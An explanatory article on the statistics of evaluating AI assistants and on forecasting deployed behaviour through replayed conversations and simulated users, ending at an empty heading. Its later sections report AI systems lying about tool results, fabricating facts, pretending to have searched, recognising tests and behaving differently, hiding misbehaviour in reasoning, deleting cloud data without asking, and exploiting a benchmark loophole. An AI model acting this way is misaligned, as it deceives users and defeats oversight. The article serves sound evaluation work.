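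If the shop only wants to know how the assistant does on those 200 emails, the choice of cases adds no uncertainty and the variance is μ_w/(NR). The standard error is then 1.7 points with one run per case and 0.8 with five. In a 2026 publication, NIST, the US standards agency, separates "benchmark accuracy" from "generalized accuracy". ExecutiveGov explains that the first refers to a fixed set of questions and the second to the wider population of similar questions. Customers will send new requests, so the shop mostly needs generalized accuracy.

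Miller advises against lowering the temperature to remove run-to-run variation. In one of Miller's examples, a model answers true/false questions, and its chance of being right varies uniformly between 0 and 1 across questions. At temperature 0, the model always answers correctly where that chance was above one half and always fails on the rest. The variation between runs disappears, but the variance between questions triples from 1/12 to 1/4. This equals the previous total of the two variances, and repeated runs can no longer reduce any of it.

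### Related cases

The formula assumes that the shop chose its cases independently. If the shop runs short of emails and rewrites each of the 200 in five ways, the resulting 1,000 cases will provide far less information than 1,000 independent ones. An assistant that misreads the delivery date in one version of an email will probably misread it in the others.

Statisticians call such groups clusters. Miller's correction starts from the ordinary standard error SE₀ and adds a term for cases that pass or fail together:

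SE² = SE₀² + (1/n²) Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

Here sᵢ is the score on case i, s̄ is the average score, and the sum pairs every case with every other case in its cluster. If all clusters have m cases and scores within a cluster have a correlation of ρ, the correction multiplies the standard error by about √(1 + (m − 1)ρ). With five rewordings and a correlation of 0.7, the factor is about 1.95, so the shop's standard error is 2.8 points instead of 1.4.

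On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found that the clustered standard error was 1.34 points, compared with 0.44 for the ordinary one. On MGSM, which contains the same arithmetic problems in many languages, clustering nearly doubled the standard error.

Repeated runs of one case are a cluster too. Treating 200 cases with five runs each as 1,000 independent results will give a standard error of 1.4 points when the real one is 2.8. Readers can often spot this mistake from the description of the test alone.

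### Comparing two versions on the same cases

Before a release, the shop mainly wants to know whether the candidate is better or worse than the current version. It should run both on the same cases and compare them case by case:

| | Candidate passes | Candidate fails |
|---|---|---|
| Current version passes | 132 | 8 |
| Current version fails | 22 | 38 |

The current version passes 70% and the candidate 77%. If the shop treated these as two unrelated pass rates, the difference would have a standard error of 4.4 points and a 95% interval from −1.6 to 15.6, so the candidate might be no better. But both versions got the same result on 170 of the 200 cases. Calculating the standard error from the difference on each case instead gives 2.7 points and an interval from 1.7 to 12.3.

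Pairing helps because many cases are hard for both versions, and that shared difficulty cancels out. The variance of the difference falls by 2 Cov(x_A, x_B)/n, where x_A and x_B are the two versions' average scores on each case. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) reports correlations of 0.3 to 0.7 between frontier models' question scores on popular tests. In the shop's table, the correlation is 0.63.

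McNemar's test, one of the methods in the free software *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026), uses only the 30 cases where the versions differ. If the versions were equally good, each of those cases would be equally likely to favour either one, and a split at least as uneven as 22 to 8 would happen about 1.6% of the time.

Repeated runs help far more in this paired comparison than in estimating a single pass rate, because pairing has already removed most of the variation between cases and most of what remains is run-to-run variation. If μ_w is 0.06 for both versions, the per-case differences have a variance of 0.145, of which 0.12 comes from run-to-run variation. Running every case five times with each version reduces that part to 0.024 and lowers the standard error from 2.7 points to 1.6.

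A team that makes many comparisons will also find some differences by luck. If it tests 20 new prompts that make no difference, and each independent test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. Chandrahas reanalysed published scores for nine models on MMLU, a test with 14,042 questions. After a correction for all 36 possible comparisons, three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not statistically significant. The question-by-question results weren't public, so the analysis couldn't use pairing, which might have shown that some of those three gaps were significant.

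### How small a difference the test can detect

The power of a test is the probability that it detects a difference of a given size. For a paired comparison, Miller gives the number of cases as

n = (z_{α/2} + z_β)² × (ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B) / δ²

The false-alarm rate is α, the chance of missing a real difference is β, and the smallest difference the team wants to detect is δ. The variance ω² measures how much the versions' true difference varies from case to case. The σ² terms are each version's run-to-run variance (the shop's μ_w), and K_A and K_B are the numbers of runs per case. With the usual 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power, the first factor is (1.96 + 0.84)², or about 7.85.

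With 200 cases run once per version, the shop can reliably detect only differences of about 7.5 points or more. To detect a 3-point difference, it would need about 1,270 cases run once with each version, or about 430 cases run five times with each. The second plan takes more runs in total but only a third as many cases, so it may suit a shop whose staff have to write each case. In Miller's example, detecting a 3-point difference takes 969 questions, so Miller advises that new tests should have at least 1,000.

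A test with too little statistical power will usually miss a modest decline, and when it does find a difference, chance has probably exaggerated its size. A result of "no significant difference" on 50 cases is therefore poor evidence that the candidate is as good as the current version.

### Two studies that give different advice on repeats

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, February 2026) reports 60,000 runs of AI agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. The runs covered 12 combinations of three models, two scaffolds (the programs that let a model use tools) and two temperature settings. Each combination attempted all 500 problems ten times. Across its ten attempts, a combination's best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, though the agent had not changed.

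Setting the temperature to 0 didn't reduce the standard deviation of any agent's scores, and one agent's rose from 0.7 to 1.2 points. The setting also changed the performance being measured. The model DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of the problems at its recommended temperature of 1 but only 20.4% at 0.

The runs typically diverge within the first 1% of their text. In one pair at temperature 0, the first 93 tokens were identical, and then the plan was to "search" the source code in one run and to "check" it in the other. The "search" run looked in a single file and put its change in the wrong place, while the "check" run searched the whole directory and solved the problem.

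Bjarnason and colleagues recommend several runs per task. They calculate that, with a typical standard deviation of 1.5 points, each agent needs 9 full runs to detect a 2-point improvement and 36 to detect a 1-point improvement.

In June 2026, Zhou, Wen and colleagues came to nearly the opposite conclusion in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* They gave 16 models 99 recent programming problems from the practice site LeetCode, with two versions of the prompt and five runs of each. On average, a model either passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of the problems. Even unlimited repeats would have narrowed the typical model's confidence interval by only 14%, and no model's by more than 23%. Twelve of the 15 pairs of models next to each other in the ranking were too close to separate. Zhou and colleagues advise running two or three repeats to measure the two kinds of variation,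 then using the rest of the budget for new problems.

Both recommendations can be right because they apply to different questions. The figures of 9 and 36 runs account only for variation between runs, so that many runs can show that one agent is better on those 500 problems, but not that it would also be better on 500 others. Zhou and colleagues treat their problems as a sample from a larger population, and more runs on the same problems can't make up for a small sample.

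The agent's results also varied more from run to run. A standard deviation of 1.5 points over 500 problems implies a mean within-problem variance (μ_w) of about 0.11. For an agent that solves about a third of the problems, that is roughly half the total variance of a single run, compared with about a quarter for the typical model on LeetCode. An agent that works through many steps has more chances to go wrong than a model that writes one short program. Zhou and colleagues also used a low temperature of 0.3, and they warn that repeated runs may be more useful at higher temperatures.

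Cost can settle the matter. If a new case costs c_p and a run costs c_g, Zhou and colleagues show that the most precise estimate for a fixed budget comes from

R* = √(μ_w c_p / (σ_b² c_g))

If staff spend £5 of their time writing and checking each case and a run costs 5p, the shop should run each case about six times. For £1,060, it could write 200 cases and run each six times, with a standard error of 2.8 points, or write 210 cases and run each once, with a standard error of 3.2 points. If a program can generate requests almost for free, the shop should generate more of them and run each one once.

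### Differences caused by the test set-up

Repeating a test doesn't remove an error that affects every run in the same way. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes an experiment in which the same Claude model attempted the command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six limits on computing resources. The model scored 6 points higher under the most generous limit than under the strictest.

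At the strictest setting, the system stopped any task that briefly exceeded its memory allowance, and 5.8% of tasks failed because of infrastructure errors. Allowing three times the recommended resources cut this to 2.1% without significantly changing the score. Above that level, the extra resources let the model solve tasks in new ways, such as by installing large software packages, which changed what the test measured. On SWE-bench, whose tasks need fewer resources, five times the memory added only 1.54 points to the score.

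Anthropic advises scepticism about gaps of less than 3 points between models on such rankings unless the set-ups are known to match. The shop has more control because it runs both versions itself. It should give both versions the same time limits, tools and order database, and alternate their runs instead of testing one on Monday and the other on Friday. Anthropic's staff have noticed pass rates changing with the time of day, probably because of server traffic, though they haven't measured the effect.

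### Passing at least once and passing every time

An average pass rate doesn't show whether the same cases fail every time. Two other measures help. pass@k is the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. If a team has run each of N cases m times, and case i passed cᵢ times, the estimates are

pass@k = (1/N) Σ [1 − C(m − cᵢ, k) / C(m, k)]

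pass^k = (1/N) Σ [C(cᵢ, k) / C(m, k)]

A test case that passed 7 of 10 runs has 120 possible sets of three runs. All three runs passed in 35 of these sets, so pass^3, the estimated chance that three runs all pass, is 29%. All three failed in only one set, so pass@3, the estimated chance that at least one of three runs passes, is 99%.

The average pass rate alone isn't enough to work out either measure. Consider two assistants that both average 70%:

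| | Average pass rate | pass@3 | pass^3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every case passes 70% of the time | 70% | 97% | 34% |
| 70% of cases always pass, the rest always fail | 70% | 70% | 70% |

Anthropic's guide to testing agents gives the example of an agent with a 75% success rate, which has about a 42% chance of succeeding three times in a row. This calculation assumes that every case is equally hard, but real cases vary in difficulty. One agent that Bjarnason and colleagues tested solved 63.5% of problems on an average run. It solved 49.1% of them on all five runs, compared with the roughly 10% expected if every problem had been equally hard.

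pass@k suits a task where someone can recognise a good result and discard the others, such as writing code that has to pass a set of tests. It doesn't suit refunds, because the shop can't send three replies and cancel the two that were wrong. A customer who writes once has the average pass rate as their chance of good service, while pass^k shows whether several customers with the same problem would all get it.

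*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measured consistency in 15 models released between early 2024 and May 2026. The models attempted 165 general research tasks and 26 simulated airline customer-service tasks, five times each, at temperature 0 where that setting was available. Each task's consistency score is (2p̂ − 1)², where p̂ is the share of its runs that succeeded. The score is 1 if all five runs have the same result and 0.04 if they split three to two.

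Average scores on Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* ranged from 0.55 to 0.87. With five runs per task, those scores mean that two runs of the same task gave different results 8% to 28% of the time. The scores replace those in an early version of the team's paper, which wrongly gave a zero to every task whose runs didn't all have the same result.

Accuracy rose much faster than overall reliability over the two years, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to attempt a task, so their runs vary more. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action in each run but in a different order. In the customer-service tasks, agents most often broke the rules by getting a charge or refund wrong, which the shop also has to worry about.

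A model can score high on consistency by failing every time. The least accurate agent on the tracker, with 16.7% accuracy, scored 0.80 for consistency, close to the most accurate agent's 0.85. The shop should read a consistency score alongside the pass rate.

### Failures too rare to appear in the test

Some failures matter even when they are very rare, such as revealing one customer's address to another. If the shop checks 3,000 runs and finds none, it doesn't know that the rate is zero. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives an upper limit of about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. For 3,000 runs, the limit is about 0.1%.

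*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) multiplies the failure rate by the number of requests to get the expected number of failures. At a rate of 0.1%, that would be 10,000 failures in ten million conversations. The true number could also be zero, and the test results can't rule out either number. To lower the upper limit on the failure rate to one in a million, the shop would need three million clean runs and a grader that almost never missed a failure.

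The rule also requires independent runs. Suppose one request in a hundred has a feature that always makes the assistant reveal an address, and the shop reaches 3,000 runs by repeating 200 cases 15 times each. There is a 13% chance that none of the 200 cases has that feature. The shop would then see 3,000 clean runs and report a limit of 0.1%, when the true rate is 1%.

Real failures cluster this way. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) reports that 81.7% of prompt-model combinations had no failures in three runs, while a few prompts failed all three times. Three runs are too few to show that a prompt is reliable, since one that fails 10% of the time will pass all three 73% of the time.

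Researchers are looking for ways to measure rare failures without millions of runs. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) describes adjusting a model so that it fails more often, measuring that higher failure rate, and using it to estimate the original one. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, search a model's internal activity for states that lead to a particular output. They target probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, where ordinary sampling isn't feasible, but have tested the method only on very small models. Both approaches need access to a model's internal workings, which a shop renting its model doesn't have.

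The shop can write cases designed to provoke the failure, although these won't show how often it would happen in normal use. Better still, it can use ordinary code to make some failures impossible. For example, if the assistant cannot look up another customer's record, the shop doesn't have to estimate how often it would reveal one.

### A regression test with a fixed threshold

According to Anthropic's guide, the pass rate on regression tests should be close to 100%. But if the assistant's behaviour varies, requiring every run to pass will block good versions. A version that passes 95% of runs has about a 1 in 30,000 chance of passing 200 in a row.

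*AgentAssay* (2026) treats a regression test as a choice between two hypotheses, that the system has got worse and that it hasn't. Before running anything, the team has to choose the smallest drop that matters, the false-alarm rate it will accept, and the number of runs, which determines how often the test will catch such a drop.

Say the current version passes 95% of routine refund requests, and the manager decides that a fall to 90% would be unacceptable. The shop draws 200 new requests from its generator, runs the candidate once on each, and rejects it if 16 or more fail. This rule rejects a candidate that still passes 95% of requests 4.4% of the time, and rejects one that has fallen to 90% in 86% of cases. If the shop isn't sure of the 95% figure, it should run the current version on the same requests and use a paired comparison.

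When a test fails, developers are often tempted to run it again and release the version if it passes. The chance of catching the fall to 90% is 86% with one attempt, but 63% with up to three attempts and 46% with up to five.

The effect is even worse for a single case. An assistant that promises the wrong amount in half its replies has a 97% chance of passing at least once in five tries. Rerunning a test until it passes replaces the average pass rate with pass@k, the chance of at least one pass in k tries, even though the customer gets only one reply.

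A surprising failure is worth investigating. The developer can run that case another 20 times to find out how often it fails, as long as the results include every run and the original verdict stands until someone has found and fixed the cause. The developer can also repeat a run that a server crash interrupted. The team should define in advance what counts as a crash and count crashes for each version, because a candidate version that needs more memory may be causing them.

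A team can save money by using a sequential test, which *AgentAssay* adapts from work by the statistician Abraham Wald, to stop early. After each run, the test updates a ratio: the likelihood of the results so far at a 90% pass rate, divided by their likelihood at a 95% pass rate. Each failure multiplies the ratio by 0.10/0.05 = 2, and each pass by 0.90/0.95, or about 0.95. With a 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power, the team rejects the candidate when the ratio reaches 16 and accepts it when the ratio falls to 0.21. The test can therefore end after four runs if all of them fail, or after 29 if all of them pass.

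## Forecasting behaviour from replayed and simulated conversations

The shop now has a pass rate and knows how precise it is. That rate forecasts what customers will experience only if they send the same kinds of requests as those in the test, in the same proportions. A team with records of past conversations can replay them and let the candidate write the replies. If it needs longer conversations, or has no records, it can have a language model play the customer.

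### Why hard prompts can't give a failure rate

Many safety tests use prompts chosen for their difficulty, so their results can be far from what happens in ordinary use. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that 17.8% of GPT-5.5's replies to hard prompts about harassment broke OpenAI's rules. On a sample of ordinary conversations, OpenAI estimated the rate at 0.056%, about 300 times lower. OpenAI warns that error rates on the hard prompts do not represent average traffic.

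The rate in use depends on how common each kind of request is. If requests of kind k make up a share wₖ of the traffic, and the assistant fails on a fraction fₖ of them, then

failure rate in use = Σ wₖ fₖ

A hard test set measures fₖ for a few kinds of request but does not measure wₖ. Suppose one refund request in 200 is as hard as those in the shop's hard set. Version A fails 20% of the hard requests and 0.1% of the rest, so it fails 0.2% of the time in use. Version B fails only 10% of the hard requests but 0.5% of the rest, so it fails 0.55% of the time. Version B does better on the hard set but would fail customers nearly three times as often.

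### The five steps of deployment simulation

In June 2026, OpenAI published a method called deployment simulation, which replays past conversations with the candidate's reply in place of the old one. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, divide it into five steps. The shop could follow them with the current assistant's logs:

1. Pick 20,000 customer messages at random from recent conversations. For each, keep the conversation up to and including that message and delete everything after it. The part that remains is the prefix.
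2. Have the candidate write the next reply to each prefix, in a set-up as close as possible to the real product.
3. Search the new replies for kinds of failure that nobody has listed yet. OpenAI uses an automated audit for this.
4. Add any new kinds to the list, freeze a grader for each kind, and count. If the candidate promises the wrong amount in 60 of the 20,000 replies, the forecast is 300 per 100,000.
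5. After release, run the same graders on real conversations and compare the rates with the forecasts.

The graders have to stay fixed for the same reason as the shop's criteria. From the fifth step, the team learns how far to trust its next forecast.

### How good the forecasts were

Williams and colleagues tested the method on the models in ChatGPT's GPT-5 series that reason before they answer. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, all from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They left out business accounts and conversations with attached files, so the results describe only part of ChatGPT's traffic.

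For GPT-5.4, the researchers forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven involved harmful content, such as harassment, and the other nine included inventing facts and lying about what a tool had returned. For comparison, they used OpenAI's hard prompts, which cover nine of the eleven harmful-content categories.

The simplest forecast is whether a behaviour will become more or less common. Across the launches of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the rate of one of those nine kinds of content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. Replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them, and the hard prompts did so in 7.

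That gap depends heavily on one category. Three of the hard prompts' six misses concerned extremist content, where no model failed any hard prompt, so the test could not predict any change. This is a real weakness of a test set that has become too easy, but without that category, replay was right in 9 of 10 cases and the hard prompts in 7. Counting small changes as well, replay was right in 20 of 27 cases and the hard prompts in 16. For GPT-5.4 alone, each method was right in 7 of the 9 categories.

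Replay also forecasts the rates themselves. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a median error of 1.5 times, so a typical forecast for a behaviour that occurs 10 times in 100,000 replies would be about 15 or 6.7. Some of the GPT-5.4 forecasts were much better than that and some much worse:

| Behaviour, per 100,000 replies | Rate with the previous model | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Actual rate |
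|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, a model uses the web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had performed a search. The forecast was too low by a factor of 21, and it predicted a decrease when the behaviour actually became three times as common. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that errors this large limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

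#### Replay against a guess of no change

A forecast has to beat a cheap guess to be worth the effort. The cheapest is that every behaviour will stay as common as it was with the previous model. Williams and colleagues compared the two using a score that penalises a forecast more heavily the less likely it made the observed count:

score = −[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)] / N

Here p is the forecast rate, K is the number of replies that showed the behaviour, and N is the number examined. Lower scores are better. Replay scored better than the guess in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. The p-value was 0.66, so the test gave no evidence that replay was better overall.

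A few common behaviours dominated that average. Leaving out fabricated facts would have put replay ahead, while leaving out lying about tools would have put it much further behind.

Replay came closer to the actual rate than a guess of no change in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. The first result makes replay look better than it is, because a guess of no change is always off by at least that factor in those 11 categories. Also, nobody knows before a release which categories will change that much.

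#### When the forecasts were made

Williams and colleagues registered their first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out. After the release, they improved the replay software and registered new forecasts on 20 April. Nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day, so they could not have adjusted the forecasts to fit them. But a team deciding in March whether to release the model would have had only the first set of forecasts.

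The March forecasts did not significantly beat either the guess of no change (p = 0.64) or rates estimated from the hard prompts (p = 0.13). The April forecasts did beat the hard-prompt rates (p = 0.006). But after seeing the outcomes, Williams and colleagues found mistakes in the comparison figures, and correcting them weakened that result to p = 0.047. They therefore don't treat it as confirmation.

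The evidence on finding new failures is also thin. The researchers know of only one significant new kind of misbehaviour in ChatGPT during the period, calculator hacking, first seen in GPT-5.1. When they later ran the audit on replayed conversations, it found the behaviour, so it would probably have done so before release. But the behaviour was fairly common, and a rarer one would have been harder to find.

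### Environment error and traffic error

A forecast can be wrong because the replay differs from the real product, or because users' conversations have changed since the old ones took place. To separate the two, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4 on conversations from GPT-5.2 and, after release, on its own conversations. The total error is the product of two ratios:

forecast / actual rate = (rate on old conversations / rate on own conversations) × (rate on own conversations / actual rate)

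The first ratio is the traffic error, since only the conversations differ. The second is the environment error, since the model and the source of conversations are the same and only the replay software differs from the real product. One ratio can be above 1 and the other below it, so the errors sometimes cancel out.

Most of the largest errors came from the environment. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was generating replies with software that differed from the live product's, a mismatch they have since fixed.

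Traffic error may be harder to remove, because nobody can collect next month's conversations in advance. The rates of many behaviours varied more from week to week under one model than between that model and the next. Changes to ChatGPT's hidden instructions may explain part of the weekly variation. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling the most recent conversations, although they used a longer period themselves.

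The shop can measure its environment error before any release by replaying the current version on its own conversations. Suppose the current version promised the wrong amount in 80 of the 20,000 real replies but in only 40 of the replayed ones. Something in the replay is preventing half the errors, so the candidate's forecast of 300 per 100,000 is probably too low as well. OpenAI made this check for GPT-5.5 and found that its estimates sometimes had significant biases. Until the shop finds the cause, it should compare the candidate's replay with the current version's replay, not with the live figures. Any error that affects both versions equally will then cancel out.

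### Simulated tools

Tools are the hardest part of the environment to reproduce, because their results depend on things outside the conversation. Suppose that in June the shop replays a conversation from March, and the candidate looks up the order in the live database. The kettle now appears to have arrived about 90 days ago, so the candidate refuses a refund that was due in March. The grader would mark this wrong, although the candidate applied the policy correctly to the record it retrieved. To prevent this, the shop needs to restore the records as they stood at the time of the conversation. It also needs to connect the candidate to a fake payment service, or the replay could send customers real money.

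An agent that writes code can make hundreds of tool calls in one task, and some of them change files or contact other services. Letting an unreleased model make these calls on live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to forecast. Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model produce the tools' responses. They tested this method on about 120,000 coding tasks from OpenAI's staff.

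To check how realistic the simulated runs were, the researchers showed a judge model one real and one simulated run of the same task and asked which was real. At first, the judge chose the simulated run 11.6% of the time. The researchers then gave the tool simulator the original run, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool calls and responses, and read-only access to network services. After these changes, the judge chose the simulated run 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected if it could not tell the two apart.

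### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, it will behave worse in use than it did in testing. Williams and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in three ways with GPT-5.2. They asked a separate copy of the model whether each run was a test or real use. They also had monitors search the model's written reasoning for mentions of an alignment test and, separately, for any thoughts about how people would grade or oversee it.

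| Measure | Real conversations | Replayed conversations | Standard evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector labels the run a test | 5.38% | 5.12% | 98.9% to 100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 0% to 26.8% |
| Reasoning considers grading or oversight | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84% to 76% |

The detector mostly relied on obvious clues in the standard evaluations, such as exam-style questions. Many of the real conversations it mislabelled came from people trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork. Replayed conversations start with messages from real conversations, so they contain few of these clues.

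Later results with tools are less reassuring. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a replay of 54,218 coding tasks from OpenAI's staff. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of runs, compared with 2.8% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. When a judge had to pick the real run from a pair, it chose Astra's simulated run 42.6% of the time. OpenAI considers the judge's results a better guide to the replay's realism than the awareness rates, because several models had produced the original traffic.

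A monitor flagged 34 of Astra's runs for serious misbehaviour, such as deleting cloud data without asking, and 73 of Sol's. The difference was about as large when OpenAI left out tasks on which either model's reasoning showed awareness of being tested. Leaving out those tasks helps, but it removes only the awareness that a model writes down. According to the same card, Astra's reasoning reveals less about its misbehaviour than earlier models' did.

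A model can mention being tested even when the replay is realistic. In a forum discussion of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, one commenter points out that tool errors and files that change unexpectedly seem to make models suspect a test in real use too.

### What replay misses

OpenAI's method simulates only the next reply. If the candidate's reply is "Which order do you mean?", the log contains no answer from the customer, because the old assistant's replies didn't include that question. Williams and colleagues found in early experiments that simulating more turns did not meaningfully improve their forecasts. That may be true for ChatGPT, but a refund assistant often has to get an order number from the customer before it can decide anything, so the shop will probably need to simulate whole conversations.

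New features have no past traffic. If the candidate can book a courier to collect a faulty kettle, the logs contain no examples of customers using that feature or trying to misuse it. A model that can work unsupervised for much longer creates a similar problem. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes one that misbehaved during limited internal use in ways the existing tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on what had happened, and added safeguards before restoring it.

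The sample will usually miss rare disasters. OpenAI puts the limit of its experiments at about one occurrence in 200,000 messages. The rule of three applies here too, so testers still need hard prompts and deliberate attacks to find rarer failures.

Protecting customers' privacy can also distort the results. OpenAI removes personal details before replaying conversations, and it suspects that this caused false alarms about fabricated facts in the GPT-5.5 tests. If the shop deleted every order number, the assistant could no longer look up the orders. The shop should instead replace each number with an invented one and make the same change in its copy of the database.

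### What a team without logs can do

Outside researchers, who lack access to ChatGPT's private logs, can use WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Its creators offered free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to people who agreed to have their anonymised chats released. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations with each of three GPT-5 models and compared the results with real use.

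Forecasts from WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent ChatGPT conversations. When the researchers used WildChat to predict which of two models would misbehave less in a given category, they were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. WildChat is therefore useful for a rough picture of common failures, but too unreliable for choosing between two versions that behave similarly.

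Outsiders usually can't see a model's private reasoning either. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) repeated the exercise with more models and hid the reasoning from the grader. The average error for deceptive and similar behaviour rose only from a factor of 3.6 to a factor of 4.0, but forecasts for concealed uncertainty became about three times worse.

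WildChat was much less useful for forecasting behaviour involving tools and longer tasks. Errors in the six categories most relevant to this behaviour were about 37 times as large as in the others. About two thirds of the conversations in the sample had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted only of a greeting.

Few of those conversations would resemble a refund request. A shop with no chat logs would do better to replay its old support emails, removing the staff's answer and everything after it. People write differently in emails than in chats, so the forecasts would still have some traffic error. The shop can reduce it by replacing the emails with real chats once it has enough.

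### How user simulators work

A user simulator is a language model that plays the user in a test conversation. Unlike a log, it can reply to any question from the candidate model. OpenAI, for example, uses simulators for conversations about mental health, where a harmful pattern may appear only after many messages.

The best-known tests of this kind belong to the τ-bench family, which includes the airline tests that Claude Opus 4.5 "failed" by finding a loophole. For each task, the simulator gets a brief that the agent can't see. According to *UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026), a brief contains a persona, a goal, the facts the user knows and doesn't know, and any special instructions. The simulator also follows general rules, which require it to reveal information only when the agent asks, not to invent facts, and to continue until it has reached the goal. In some tasks, it also has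 its own tools, such as a switch for a phone's flight mode.

The agent has a policy, a database and tools. The two models take turns until the conversation ends, and then code compares the database with the expected final state. In the original τ-bench, the agent's replies must also contain certain facts.

For the shop's fourth test case, the brief might read:

> You bought a kettle for £34 and a toaster for £18 in one order. The kettle leaks and you want your money back for it, but you are keeping the toaster. You don't remember the order number, but you can find it in an email if the assistant asks. Don't mention the toaster unless it comes up. Write short messages, as you would on a phone. Stop when you have a refund or a clear refusal.

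The shop could run this brief against both versions overnight and check the £34.00 refund in the records. The result will depend partly on how well the simulator plays its role.

### Simulated users compared with real people

Changing the simulator can change the agent's score as much as changing the agent. Jain and Sandhu ran the same GPT-5.5 agent on 375 tasks with seven different models playing the user. The agent's average success rate ranged from 64.4% to 79.6%. Each pairing attempted each task only once, so chance explains some of the differences, but a team that changed simulators between versions of its agent could easily mistake the simulator's effect for an improvement in the agent.

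In 24.4% of the successful conversations, the simulator broke at least one of its rules, most commonly by giving information too early. One simulated customer began by giving a name and phone number before the agent had asked for either. This hardly affected the success rate, but in successful conversations the agent made about one fewer tool call on average. It passed without doing all the work of identifying the customer and the problem.

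These figures depend on a language model's grading, and the grader missed some faults. In the phone tasks, code found 54 conversations in which the simulator had failed to take a required action, and the grader passed 23 of them on every criterion. Jain and Sandhu also measured only whether simulators followed their briefs, and a simulator can follow its brief perfectly without behaving like a person.

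#### An easier customer than a real one

Two larger studies replaced the simulator with people. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) recruited 451 people to play the customer in all 165 τ-bench tasks and compared them with 31 simulators. The agent, based on GPT-5.2, succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. Its success rate was higher with most of the general-purpose models that played the customer, at up to 77.8%.

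The simulated customers were easier to serve. Only 1% of GPT-4o's messages were short, compared with 29% of the people's, and 49% were polite, compared with 15.3%. Simulators tended to supply names and order numbers without being asked. When something went wrong, people complained, while simulators often politely suggested another approach. An assistant that copes well with simulated customers may do much worse with a person who sends a curt message and leaves out the order number.

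The study also tested the database check that decides whether a τ-bench run passes. People judged 70.6% of the failed conversations to be successful, and 33% of the passed ones to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. Some disagreement is to be expected, because a customer can't see whether a promised refund went through, and the check can be too narrow. Later audits also found errors in this version of τ-bench. The shop should still check its records, but should separately ask people whether the conversation solved their problem.

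*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found a different pattern, using 18 shopping tasks and an agent based on GPT-4o, an old model. The researchers had run the agent five times on each task with a simulated user, and they chose three tasks for each possible number of successes, from zero to five. The average simulated success rate was therefore 50%. With participants in the United States, the agent's success rate was close to that, at 45.2%.

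The averages hid large differences between levels. Where the agent had always failed with simulated users, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with people. Where it had passed 60% of simulated runs, it managed only 39% with people. Part of the first gap may be chance, since a task that has failed five times in a row can still pass on the sixth. Seshadri and colleagues summarised the mismatch as a weighted average over the levels:

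calibration error = Σ wᵢ |sᵢ(people) − sᵢ(simulated)|

Here sᵢ is the success rate at level i, and wᵢ is that level's share of the conversations with people. The error was 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for speakers of African American Vernacular English. The agent also succeeded less often with the second group, 39.4% of the time compared with 50.6%. A shop that tested only with simulated customers would probably have missed this.

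The people in both studies were also acting. They followed a written task and had no money at stake, so a real customer with a leaking kettle may be less patient.

#### Whether better simulators close the gap

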